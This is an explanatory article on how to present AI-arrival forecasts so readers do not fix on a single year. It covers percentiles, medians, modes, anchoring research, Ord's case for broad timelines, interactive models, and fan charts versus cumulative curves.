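# How to present AI forecasts so that they are not reduced to one number

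## What an AI forecast contains and how it gets reduced to one number

An AI forecast estimates when a development in artificial intelligence will happen, or how likely it is to happen by a given date. Companies, research groups and online platforms publish these forecasts, and people use them to choose careers, fund research programmes and draft laws. Most of the forecasts cover a wide range of years, but people who hear about them tend to remember only one year. A forecast that gives a single value, such as "2031", with no indication of uncertainty is called a point forecast. Forecasters in older fields, especially inflation, weather and climate, have developed formats that show more than a single value. Most of the controlled evidence on how readers interpret these formats also comes from those fields, so conclusions about whether they would make readers of AI forecasts focus less on one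 number rely partly on analogy.

A forecast needs an event that people can recognise when it happens. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead revise the forecast regularly, so they date each version (in August 2026 their expected dates moved slightly earlier). The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of nine predictions with "AGI 2027". AGI is artificial general intelligence, loosely a machine that can do most of the mental work people do. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean essay on how anyone could grade that prediction, points out that it comes without a definition. LEAP, a panel of experts and practised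 forecasters, defined AGI as AI that does 90% of non-physical work better than experts in the top tenth, at no more than five times the human cost. The panel's median forecast was 2050. Nobody can tell how much of the 23-year gap comes from different meanings of AGI rather than different expectations about AI.

### An invented forecast

Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster publishes the following forecast about a well-defined AI milestone. The numbers are invented for illustration.

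| By the end of | Probability that the milestone has arrived | Probability added since the row above | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 25% | 15% | 15% |
| 2031 | 50% | 25% | about 8% |
| 2040 | 75% | 25% | about 3% |
| 2060 | 90% | 15% | under 1% |
| Later, or never | | 10% | unknown |

The table is a coarse version of a distribution, the full set of possible outcomes with the probability given to each. Plotting the second column against the date and joining the points gives a cumulative curve, which shows the probability that the milestone has been reached by each date. The curve rises from zero to 90% in 2060 and can never fall. The milestone is more likely to arrive in periods where the curve is steeper. The last column of the table gives that steepness, assuming the forecaster spreads the probability evenly within each row.

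A percentile is the date at which the curve reaches a given percentage, so the 10th percentile here is the end of 2027. The 50th percentile, or median, is the end of 2031, with half the probability on either side of it. The mode, or most likely year, is 2028, with a probability of 15%. The mode is an odd summary of this forecast, because the forecaster sees a 75% chance that the milestone will not have been reached by the end of 2028.

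The 50% interval, from the 25th to the 75th percentile, runs from the end of 2028 to the end of 2040. The 80% interval, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, runs from the end of 2027 to the end of 2060. The remaining 20% of the probability is split evenly between arrival during 2027 and arrival after 2060 or never. The 80% interval is lopsided, starting four years before the median and ending 29 years after it.

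The forecaster cannot supply a mean, the average date weighted by probability, because it depends on how late the last 10% of the probability falls. With the probability spread evenly inside each row, the first 90% adds about 7.1 years to the average wait. The last 10% adds a tenth of whatever average wait one assigns to it. If the average date for that 10% is the end of 2080, the mean falls in mid-2039. If it is the end of 2126, a century after the forecast, the mean falls in early 2044, and if it is five centuries after the forecast, the mean falls in early 2084. If any share of that 10% stands for "never", there is no finite mean. The median is the end of 2031 in every case. Nobody has evidence about AI that would settle which of these tails is right.

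So a forecaster whose opinion never changed could sincerely answer "when?" with 2028, 2031 or 2039. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) quotes the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who point out that people asked for their "best prediction", with no definition of "best", may report a mean, a median, a mode or something else. Which one is best depends on the penalty for being wrong. The mean minimises the expected penalty if the penalty grows with the square of the error, and the median does if it grows in proportion to the error.

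Gneiting uses a simulation of a volatile asset price to show how much it can matter when a forecast's summary doesn't suit the measure used to judge it. A "statistician" knows the process that generates the price and predicts its true mean each day. A "pessimist" predicts 0.05 every day, and an "optimist" predicts 5. Over 100,000 days, the pessimist had a slightly smaller average absolute error than the statistician (0.96 against 0.97), and the optimist had a smaller average error relative to the forecast (0.87 against 0.97). The statistician did worse in these comparisons, despite knowing the process, because the mean was the wrong summary for those measures. An AI forecaster who publishes only a year risks the same problem, since readers will judge the forecast by their own measures.

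### Anchoring, in two senses

Anchoring happens when a number people have seen pulls their own later estimates toward it. In the classic demonstration, from *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up. They then asked people to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw the number 10 and 45% in the group that saw 65.

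The effect has held up. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, puts the average at 0.825 standard deviations, which is large and remains so after corrections for journals' tendency to publish positive results. But the effect appears weaker, or absent, when the number is random, as it was with the wheel. A published forecast comes from someone who has presumably thought about the question, so a reader who hasn't should move towards it. Some of the effect is therefore just learning. It becomes a problem when the reader moves further than the forecast warrants, or settles on 2031 as *the* year when the forecaster gives that year a chance of about 8%.

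Forecasters anchor on their own figures too. In most of the studies that Tversky and Kahneman reviewed, the truth fell outside the ranges people were 98% sure of about 30% of the time. They argued that this is partly because people start from a best estimate and adjust outwards too little. They tested this with 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking. One group named values that they thought the truth would fall above or below at odds of 9 to 1. A second group, shown the median of those values and asked for the odds, said only 3 to 1. The two tasks are formally the same but have different starting points. Manski (2018), in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, notes that other psychologists consider such findings fragile, because people often express more uncertainty when the wording changes. Still, a forecaster who starts from "2031" and only then asks how far off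 it might be risks giving too narrow a range before any reader sees the forecast.

Central bankers also use the word "anchoring", but for something they want. *The Anchoring of Inflation Expectations in the Euro Area* (Burban and Guilloux-Nefussi, 2025) gives a loose definition, in which inflation expectations are anchored if they stay stable around the central bank's target in the medium to long run. Euro area inflation peaked at 10.6% in October 2022, and Burban and Guilloux-Nefussi credit anchored expectations with bringing it down without as large a rise in interest rates. Besides an average near the target, Bates, Meyler and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing inflation expectations (de‑)anchoring and what survey-based metrics are telling us*, look for longer-term expectations that do not follow every short-term shock, and for disagreement and uncertainty that stay contained.

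Showing the uncertainty in a forecast can make it anchor readers' expectations less. That is a drawback for a central bank, but it is the aim of an AI forecaster who fears that readers will fix on a single year such as 2031. *Should central banks communicate uncertainty in their projections?* describes a laboratory economy in which participants forecast inflation. Exact point projections reduced their disagreement and uncertainty, but adding a distribution to the point muted many of these effects, which the paper calls benefits. *Anchors aweigh?* (McMahon, Naylor and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-stage experiment with 1,600 people in the UK, in which point forecasts anchored expectations marginally more than forecasts that showed the uncertainty.

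The values differ because expectations of inflation help determine inflation, in the laboratory economy as in a real one, so when people converge on the bank's figure, they make it more accurate. Expectations about when an AI milestone will arrive don't directly affect when it does, though they may have some effect through investment. When people converge on 2031, their forecasts become more uniform without becoming better informed. Both experiments concern inflation over short horizons, and neither tested a forecast that runs to 2060.

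### Three different failures

When "2031" displaces the rest of the table, one of three things may have gone wrong. The figure may have pulled a reader's own estimate toward it, so that someone who would have guessed 2045 now guesses 2034. A reader may think the forecast is more certain than it is, taking "2031" to mean roughly 2030 to 2032 when the forecaster's 80% interval ends in 2060. Or a journalist may understand the whole table but write only that the milestone is due in 2031, so the journalist's readers never see the range. Many outlets similarly turned the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* into a precise prediction.

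A format can help in one way and fail in another. A fan chart, which draws the future part of a time series as shaded bands of probability, might teach readers that the range is wide, yet their own best guess might still sit on the line through the middle. If a sentence gives two dates, people might repeat both, but readers might still settle on a central value.

*Perspectives on econometric modelling to inform policy*, a British interview study about minimum prices for alcohol, quotes an academic who thought that supporters of the policy treated its modelled benefits as too certain. The academic did not expect ministers to say "40 fewer deaths plus or minus 35", and hoped only for some acknowledgement that the figure came from a model. This academic already understood the uncertainty, so showing them a better chart would not have changed what ministers said. For the same reason, an experiment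 that measures readers' estimates is not evidence of how newspapers will cover a forecast, and readers may still be overconfident when newspapers do report the range.

### Why people want one figure, and when one is enough

Gneiting holds that forecasts should be probability distributions, and attributes the persistence of single-number forecasts to decisions, market mechanisms, reporting requirements, communication and tradition. Manski, who has long urged economists to publish ranges, adds that incentives also favor single numbers. The econometrician Jerry Hausman told him at a conference in 1988 that a client needs a single number and that a consultant cannot offer a range instead. Statistical agencies have an incentive to look exact, since openly doubting their figures could reduce their funding. Researchers get more credit for strong findings than for findings reported as wide ranges.

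The US Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills will cost, shows how forecasters, officials and reporters encourage each other to rely on a single number. In 2017 it predicted that a health care bill would cut federal deficits by $337 billion over ten years. It said the estimate was uncertain but gave no numerical range. A former director had told the economist Charles Manski that Congress would be highly displeased to see uncertainty in such figures, and the media mostly take them at face value. Yet in 1996 another economist, writing about the related job of estimating tax revenue, thought that in many cases forecasters could honestly report half or twice the published number.

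Officials may prefer single figures less strongly than is often assumed. *Dealing with uncertainties in environmental burden of disease assessment* says that most policy makers feel more comfortable with single, undisputed numbers. But *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, from the European Food Safety Authority, disputes the claim that risk managers do not want to hear about uncertainty, saying that many do. Manski finds little support in psychology for the idea that people in general cannot cope with uncertainty, since they vary a great deal in how they respond to it.

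A better defence of the single figure is that planning as if 2031 were certain saves the effort of thinking about other years. Manski works out when this is safe. Suppose outcomes are scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and *p* is the probability of the case one plans for. Weighing all the cases can then improve the expected result by at most 1 − *p* − *pg*, where *g* is the gap, in the planned-for case, between the best action and the next best. The shortcut is fine if that maximum gain is worth less than the effort saved. In the invented forecast, *p* for 2031 is about 0.08, so the maximum is above 0.8 whatever *g* is, and the argument gives little support for planning around that year alone. Someone who acts as if the date were known also has no reason to spread money across early and late arrival or to seek better evidence, though both are sensible responses to uncertainty.

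Some uses need a single number. The United States allocates seats in the House of Representatives by state population, which it cannot do with ranges, so the Census Bureau has to produce one figure per state, even though those figures contain errors. One figure is also enough for a decision with one threshold. The EFSA paper says that once somebody has defined the level of certainty that "safe" requires, the assessors can answer yes or no without qualification. Suppose a foundation is considering a five-year training programme that will be worthless if the AI milestone arrives before the end of 2031, and its board has agreed to go ahead if the chance of that is below 60%. If the forecaster says the chance is 50%, the board can approve the programme, and the probabilities for 2040 or 2060 would not change the decision.

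The foundation needed a probability for its own date, but another reader needs a different figure. Suppose a ministry must choose when to have its emergency plans ready, and each year of being late costs three times as much as each year of being early. The ministry minimizes its expected cost by being ready by the 25th percentile, the end of 2028, which is three years before the median. Someone who publishes a forecast for the general public does not know which of these readers will use it.

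## Choosing which figures to publish from a full distribution

Publishing the whole distribution would let the foundation, the ministry and everyone else look up the figure they need. But readers would see it as a curve, a table or a sentence, and each format makes some figures easier to see than others. A forecaster who wants to avoid giving only a single year therefore still has to decide which figures to show first and which to leave in a data file that few people will open.

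### Ord's argument for broad timelines

People who work on AI call their estimates of when advanced AI will arrive "timelines", and they mostly argue about whether timelines are short or long. In 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, argued that most people should have broad timelines instead. He points out that well-informed people in different fields still disagree by as much as two decades. Anyone who holds to a narrow range of years has to think it very unlikely that those who disagree see things more clearly, but among equals the others should see more clearly about half the time.

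Many of these experts also have broad distributions. Ord's main example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* project and has a reputation for expecting advanced AI soon. Kokotajlo has published a distribution for when AI will match the best human experts at nearly all mental work. When Ord wrote, its mode was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of such AI arriving by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050.

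Ord thinks no single number can sum up Kokotajlo's distribution. The only feature that stands out on the graph is its peak at 2028, and Kokotajlo thought the AI would probably not have arrived by then. The median was four years away, but Ord expects almost everyone to hear "four years" as three to five, when Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance to a wait of under one year and another 10% to a wait of over 25. Ord also thinks most people hear a named year as a deadline, so if the event hasn't happened by then, they can complain and the forecaster loses credibility, even if the forecast gave that year a low probability. Both claims about listeners are Ord's impressions, and he offers no experiment to support them.

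A single year is also a poor guide for planning. Ord illustrates this by regrouping Kokotajlo's distribution by US presidential term. The table below groups the invented forecast the same way, using the end of the calendar year before each inauguration as the cutoff.

| US presidential term | Kokotajlo's forecast | Invented forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Current, to January 2029 | 28% | 25% |
| 2029 to 2033 | 35% | 28% |
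| 2033 to 2037 | 13% | 11% |
| Later (for the invented forecast, or never) | 24% | 36% |

A planner who prepared only for the most likely term would ignore 65% of Kokotajlo's probability. Grouping the years by term also changes the most likely period in both forecasts, from 2028, which falls in the current term, to the next term.

Ord's own distribution is for the arrival of "transformative AI", meaning, loosely, AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years ahead. He told Wiblin (2026) in a July interview that 2038 was still his median, but that he couldn't rule out transformative AI arriving in nine months. He uses the distribution to decide whether to write another book, which would need about five years to have any influence. He sees a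 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives before then, so the risk of being too late reduces the book's expected value by only a fifth. Someone who planned around a single date would have ignored that risk if the date was 2038, or never started writing if it was 2028.

One critic disputed the first step, estimating a 25% chance of fully automated AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five, and said that deferring to other experts made the distribution only slightly wider and later. The strength of Ord's argument from disagreement depends on how far one believes that the people who disagree are equally good judges.

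The same critic accepted that distributions should be wide but thought most people should still plan for early arrival, because it is more dangerous, fewer people are preparing for it, and it is easier to prepare for, since the world will look much as it does now. Work aimed at early arrival also tends to stay useful if AI comes late. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord agrees that such work has special advantages and that governments do too little of it, but he would rather have different people specialise in different arrival dates than advise everyone to plan for an early one.

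Both sides of this dispute need the forecaster to publish the probability of early arrival. The invented forecast gives a 25% chance of arrival by the end of 2028. If effort does three times as much good in that case as in the others, early arrival accounts for half of the expected benefit (0.25 × 3 against 0.75 × 1). A planner can't do this calculation with only the median or the mode.

### Density or cumulative curve

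A density curve shows how the probability is spread over time. Its height is the probability per year, and the area under it between two dates is the probability of arrival between them. Most people will look at the peak, which is the mode, but the peak moves easily when the forecaster changes the width of the periods, as the example of presidential terms shows. A density curve that stops at 2060 also doesn't show the 10% probability of arrival after that year.

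A cumulative curve has no peak, and the foundation and the ministry could read their figures directly from it. The gap between the end of the curve and 100% shows the late tail. But curves of this kind, like box plots and error bars, assume some statistical literacy, as *Engaging with uncertainty when engagement is uncertain*, a 2026 article on data visualisation, points out. Even so, in an experiment on when to be at a bus stop, cumulative curves were among the formats that led to the best decisions.

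A forecaster can print a few points from the cumulative curve as text, such as 25% by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2031, and 75% by the end of 2040. Readers then don't need to know how to read a graph, and only the year next to 50% might look like the single answer.

### How many percentiles

In their August 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues each gave three percentiles for the arrival date of the Automated Coder, assuming companies go as fast as technically feasible.

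| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Width of 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | about 3 years |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 23 years |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | about 43 years |

The three forecasters' medians span just over two years, so a reader who saw only those would think they nearly agree. But their 90th percentiles are 40 years apart. Kokotajlo thinks the Automated Coder is very unlikely to take until 2031, while Lifland sees a 10% chance that it will take until late 2070 or longer.

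In the discussion of Ord's argument, two people disagreed about whether ordinary readers could follow such a table. One said that most friends would need an hour and a drawing to understand a distribution. The other suggested giving three figures, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, since American colleges report admitted students' test scores in a similar way and parents seem to understand them. A fuller version would add the 5th and 95th. The first person thought that more than 90% of people would find three numbers even more confusing than two.

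Ord admitted that he didn't know the best answer, but suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. This gives listeners no central year to settle on, but "can't rule out" could mean 2% or 40%. A version with numbers is hardly longer, and for the invented forecast it would be "a 1 in 4 chance by the end of 2028, and a 3 in 4 chance by the end of 2040".

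Research on weather forecasts suggests that lay people can use forecast intervals better than they can explain them. Joslyn and Savelli (2021), in *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*, review experiments from their own laboratory and others. In one, some people saw only a single forecast temperature and others also saw an 80% interval. Those with the interval gave a narrower range of temperatures that wouldn't surprise them and made better decisions about when to issue a freeze warning. In earlier work, most people could not accurately explain the interval in their own words, yet numerical uncertainty helped people with a high school education or less as much as those with a college education.

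The interval narrowed people's expectations because they already knew that temperature forecasts can be wrong, and had assumed larger errors than the forecast warranted. Readers of AI forecasts have no such experience. If Ord is right that they take "four years" to mean three to five, an interval that reflected the forecaster's actual uncertainty would have to widen their expectations by decades, and the temperature experiment is no evidence that an interval would do that.

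In the same experiments, people understood the interval better in words than in pictures. When it appeared as a bracket around the forecast temperature, 36% of people mistook its ends for the daytime high and the night-time low, although a key explained them. Joslyn and Savelli tried dashed lines, blurred ends and a key inside the picture, but people kept making the mistake. When the interval was in plain text, 94% correctly identified the forecast high and low. A percentile table or a sentence therefore seems a safer starting point than a small graphic.

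Extra percentiles are only useful if the forecaster can tell them apart. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, describes software developers who estimated how long their tasks would take. Their intervals were equally wide whether the developers were supposed to be 90%, 75% or 50% sure. Extra percentiles from such forecasters would make a table more detailed without making it more informative.

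### Narrow or wide intervals

A forecaster with room for only one interval must choose its width. Rinne and Mazzocco (2013), in *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, tested what people infer from intervals of different widths. They gave 194 students the average annual rainfall of four fictitious towns, each with an interval. The intervals covered 60%, 75%, 90% or 95% of years, but all implied the same bell-shaped distribution. The students then quickly estimated the chance that next year's rainfall would fall within 3, 6 and 9 inches of the average. The right answers were about 38%, 68% and 86%.

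Students came fairly close with the 60% and 75% intervals, but put too little probability near the average with the 90% and 95% intervals. Rinne and Mazzocco also checked which shape best fitted each student's answers. A flat distribution, with every amount in the range equally likely, fitted best for 32 of the 194 students after the 60% interval and for 94 after the 95% interval. Each fit rests on only three answers, so individual classifications are rough, but the number of flat fits rose steeply across the four intervals. Students who were better at mathematics were more likely to treat the distribution as flat.

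This favours a 50% interval over an 80% one, but readers are likely to judge a narrow interval harshly if the outcome falls outside it. Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018), in *The boundary effect*, told 248 Americans about two geologists who had predicted how far a flood would spread. One gave a 50% chance that it would reach 4 to 7 km, and the other gave a 90% chance that it would reach 2 to 9 km. A single geologist could have made both forecasts without contradiction. Participants then learned that the flood had reached 2, 3, 8 or 9 km, and rated each forecast from 1 (completely wrong) to 7 (completely correct). Ratings averaged 6.06 for the 90% interval and 3.17 for the 50% interval, although outcomes should fall outside a 50% interval about half the time.

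People treat the end of an interval as a deadline, much as Ord says they treat a single year. The milestone has a 50% chance of arriving outside a 50% interval and making the forecaster look wrong, compared with a 20% chance for an 80% interval.

Intervals protect forecasters from being held to a central value. In another of these experiments, 180 Norwegian students compared a hydrologist who said that a lake would most likely rise by 40 cm with one who said 20 to 60 cm. As the actual rise went from 40 to 50 to 60 cm, the students' rating of the single figure fell at each step, while their rating of the range hardly changed until the rise reached 70 cm. They seem to have judged the second forecast by its whole range. But they did so within minutes of reading it, and people may have to remember an AI forecast for years.

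Some forecasters worry that a range of several decades makes them look ignorant. Teigen's review finds that readers take narrow ranges as a sign of knowledge, but that this depends on the subject. For weather and climate, people trusted intervals more than single figures. People judging global temperature projections said wide ranges conveyed more uncertainty, and most also thought wide ranges were more certain to be correct.

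### Which figure should lead

A forecaster worried about anchoring might leave out the central figure and publish only a range. In three studies reported in *At Home on the Range?*, Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015) found that people vary a great deal in how they think probability is distributed within a range. According to the summary in the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, people given only a range divided fairly evenly between those who thought every value equally likely and those who thought the middle more likely, and a few thought the extremes most likely. When a best estimate and a confidence level were added, fewer people thought that all values were equally likely or that the extremes were most likely.

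*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes an older study by Johnson and Slovic in which people read that a chemical in drinking water would most likely cause cancer in 1 person in a million, but that the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 10. About half thought the highest number was the correct one. Readers may also choose the end of a range that suits them. In *Seeing What You Want to See*, Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues (2017) found that people's motives and worldviews affected how they read an ambiguous range, and that the effect was weaker once the researchers made the correct reading clear.

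A lopsided forecast makes the problem worse. A reader who spreads the probability evenly over the invented forecast's 80% interval, or imagines a bell curve centred on its middle, will put the halfway point in mid-2044. The forecaster's median is the end of 2031, more than twelve years earlier. If the median were left out to avoid anchoring, many readers would infer a worse central value themselves. It is better to publish the median, but after the interval or as one row among several by-date probabilities.

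The mode is harder to defend as the leading figure. The *AI 2027* team started writing when 2027 was Kokotajlo's median. By publication his median had moved to 2028, and rewriting the nearly finished scenario would have been a lot of work. A critic later said that naming the scenario after the most likely year was a little disingenuous, since even its authors thought the AI would probably come later. One of the authors replied that a mode is fine if it lies between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles and the forecaster is open about it. In the invented forecast, that rule would allow a mode anywhere from 2028 to the early 2050s. Readers therefore depend almost entirely on the forecaster's explanation, which gets lost when people repeat only the year in the title.

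Whichever figure is chosen as the headline needs to be labelled with the statistic it represents every time it appears. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* distinguishes a modal year, a median arrival date and an "arrival date with median parameters", partly because newspapers had compared one kind with another.

### Stating the tail

The last 10% of the invented forecast has no end date. A forecaster can handle such a tail by publishing the 90th percentile, wherever it falls. For superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, Kokotajlo's 80% interval has run from 2027 to 2195 and Lifland's from 2028 to 2165. Nobody knows enough about the 22nd century to justify the 30-year difference between those end dates. A forecaster could instead choose a round date, such as 2060 or 2100, and give the probability that the milestone will not have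 arrived by then.

People read more into a one-sided limit than it literally means. Teigen notes that someone who hears "at least 1.5 degrees" will expect a figure quite close to 1.5, because they assume a speaker who expected much more would have named a higher limit. By the same reasoning, "later than 2060" suggests the 2060s. If the forecaster means that it could take centuries or never happen, the sentence has to include that.

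The wording of a limit also affects what readers notice. A lecture with "more than 100" students sounds crowded, and one with "less than 150" sounds partly empty, though both can describe the same audience. Similarly, "a 90% chance by 2060" draws attention to arrival, and "a 10% chance that it has still not arrived in 2060" draws attention to delay. Teigen suggests alternating between complementary wordings, so a forecaster could print both.

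A softer verb can make the end of the interval sound less like a deadline. In the last experiment by Teigen and colleagues, students filled in the number in a hydrologist's statement that a lake "can" rise by a certain amount. Most chose 60 cm, the top of the official range, but they still rated the statement as reasonably accurate when the water rose by 70 cm. If the event happens after 2060, readers may therefore judge "It could take until 2060" less harshly than "2060 at the latest". The softer wording is also more accurate when the distribution has no latest possible date.

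### Releasing the data or an interactive model

A downloadable table of percentiles or file of simulated arrival dates lets readers find the figure they need for their own decision. An interactive model also lets them change the assumptions. On the AI Futures Project's website, visitors can switch between methods of forecasting the Automated Coder and share a link to a particular forecaster's distribution.

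Lifland and colleagues also offer a much simpler app with three inputs. The first is "coding uplift", the factor by which AI now speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo's median estimate is 2. The second is the time it takes for uplift minus one to double, which he puts at 5 months. The third is the uplift at which the Automated Coder would exist, which he puts at 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the app gives May 2028. A doubling time of 3.5 months would bring the date forward to November 2027. If the present uplift were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo regards as roughly a lower bound, the date would move to spring 2030. By changing the inputs, readers can learn which assumptions the date depends on, which they can't learn from a percentile table.

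But the app shows a single date at any one setting, and visitors may take the first one they see as the forecast. The project's main model used to open with Lifland's median inputs. A note on the page said so, but several newspapers reported the result as Kokotajlo's view. The team has since made Kokotajlo's inputs the default. This reduces the confusion about whose forecast is shown, but any model's default result will still look like its main forecast.

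Running a model with every input at its median may not give the median outcome. Suppose a milestone requires two stages, one after the other. Each takes 1 year with probability 0.6 or 10 years with probability 0.4, independently of the other. The median length of each stage is 1 year, so a run at median inputs gives 2 years. But the total is 2 years with probability 0.36, 11 years with probability 0.48, and 20 years with probability 0.16, so the median outcome is 11 years.

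| Stages | Total time | Probability | Probability of finishing by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both short | 2 years | 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% | 36% |
| One short, one long | 11 years | 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% | 84% |
| Both long | 20 years | 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% | 100% |

The median total is 11 years, because that is when the probability of having finished first passes 50%. Each stage will probably be short, so the run with median inputs makes both short and gives the best case, 2 years. But it is unlikely that both stages will be short, and with five such stages the chance that all are short falls below 8%. The difference between the median total and the result from median inputs depends on the stages being independent. If the two stages were always both short or both long, the total would be 2 years with probability 0.6, and the median would also be 2.

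To find the median outcome, modellers use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each input from its distribution, runs the model, records the date and repeats this thousands of times. The median of the recorded dates is the figure to publish, and every other percentile can be read from the same dates. AI Futures Project warns that this median sometimes differs significantly from the result of a single run with median inputs. Kokotajlo's published median for the Automated Coder is November 2027, six months earlier than the date the simple app gives with his median inputs, though he also takes other methods into account. An interactive model that opened with the simulated distribution, and showed the single run only when a visitor moved a slider, would make the two harder to confuse.

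## Drawing the uncertainty with fan charts, bands and curves

A forecaster with thousands of simulated outcomes can also draw them, and the right chart depends on what they simulated. A quantity such as inflation has a value at every date, so a line can show its past and a fan chart can show its possible futures. A milestone happens once, so its date needs a cumulative curve, which shows the probability that the milestone has happened by each date.

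### Building a fan chart from percentiles

To build a fan chart, a forecaster picks some future dates and simulates the quantity many times. At each date they find the same few percentiles of the simulated values, such as the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th. Lines joining the 10th and 90th percentiles across the dates form the bottom and top edges of the fan. The band between them holds 80% of the probability at each date, and a darker band from the 25th to the 75th percentile holds 50%. Joining the medians gives the central line, which the forecaster can draw or leave out.

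METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, measures their time horizons, which suit a fan chart. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would need, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months. If the doubling time is *d* months, the horizon after *t* months is 27 × 2^(*t*/*d*) hours.

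Suppose a forecaster's median doubling time for the next year is 3.6 months, with a 10% chance that it will be shorter than 3 months and a 10% chance that it will be longer than 5. The 3.6 comes from METR, but the range from 3 to 5 is illustrative, and a real forecaster would have to justify it.

| Months after November 2026 | Bottom edge, in hours (doubling every 5 months) | Median, in hours (every 3.6 months) | Top edge, in hours (every 3 months) |
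|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.0 | 27.0 | 27.0 |
| 3 | 40.9 | 48.1 | 54.0 |
| 6 | 62.0 | 85.7 | 108.0 |
| 9 | 94.0 | 152.7 | 216.0 |
| 12 | 142.5 | 272.1 | 432.0 |

After a year, the 80% band runs from about 142 to 432 hours, with a median of 272. A shorter doubling time always gives a longer horizon, so the 10th percentile of the doubling time gives the 90th percentile of the horizon, and the median doubling time gives the median horizon. The forecaster can skip the simulation here only because a single input is uncertain.

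The fan's shape depends on the scale of the axis. On an ordinary scale, the top edge after a year is 160 hours above the median and the bottom edge is 130 hours below it, so the fan leans upwards. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling takes up the same height, the top edge is two-thirds of a doubling above the median and the bottom edge is almost a whole doubling below, so the fan leans downwards. The ordinary scale also makes the near future look almost settled, because the band is 13 hours wide after three months and 290 hours wide after twelve.

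### What the bands leave out

This fan starts from a single point, as if METR had measured the 27 hours exactly. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size in the 27 hours would put the true starting value at 12 or 62 hours. Even with the doubling time fixed at 3.6 months, the horizon after a year would then be 118 or 626 hours, a wider gap than the whole fan in the table.

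The fan also depends on which past period the forecaster extrapolates from. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), Kwa, West and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, though they thought it might have shortened in 2024. With a seven-month doubling time, 27 hours would grow to only 89 hours after a year, far below the fan's bottom edge. A forecaster who thinks a return to the older rate is more than 10% likely has to draw that edge lower.

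Central banks also have difficulty deciding how wide to draw the bands. McMahon and colleagues could calculate exact bands for the inflation fan charts in their experiments because they had simulated the economy themselves. They point out that a real central bank doesn't know the correct model, and usually either sets the width from recent forecast errors or lets policymakers adjust it. Forecasts of METR's time horizons go back less than two years, so someone forecasting them has few past errors to use.

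One of those early forecasts shows how hard they are to grade. In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest time horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours, her median 24 and her 80th percentile about 40, which is one vertical slice of a fan chart with a 60% band. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative because METR had already estimated a new model's time horizon at about 12 hours. The 95% interval around that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, wider than her 60% band for the end of the year. METR's November measurement of 27 hours is close to her median, but METR used new and harder tasks, so the match doesn't establish that the forecast was good.

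Readers can also misjudge a fan chart by watching whether the outcome ever leaves the band. An 80% band contains 80% of the probability at each date, but usually a smaller share of whole paths. In the METR example, a path that starts inside the band stays inside because the doubling time is fixed for the year. Inflation, however, can move in and out of its band. If its position in the band were independent from one date to the next, it would be inside an 80% band at four dates in a row only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Leaving the band once is therefore weak evidence that the forecaster drew it too narrow.

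### Why an arrival date needs a cumulative curve

A fan chart of the invented forecast from earlier would be useless. At any date the milestone has either arrived or not, so the vertical axis would have only two values, 0 for no and 1 for yes. While the chance of arrival is between 10% and 90%, the 80% band would include both values, so the chart would be a solid block from the end of 2027 to the end of 2060. The only visible feature inside the block would be the median's jump from 0 to 1 at the end of 2031. A cumulative curve avoids this by putting the probability on the vertical axis.

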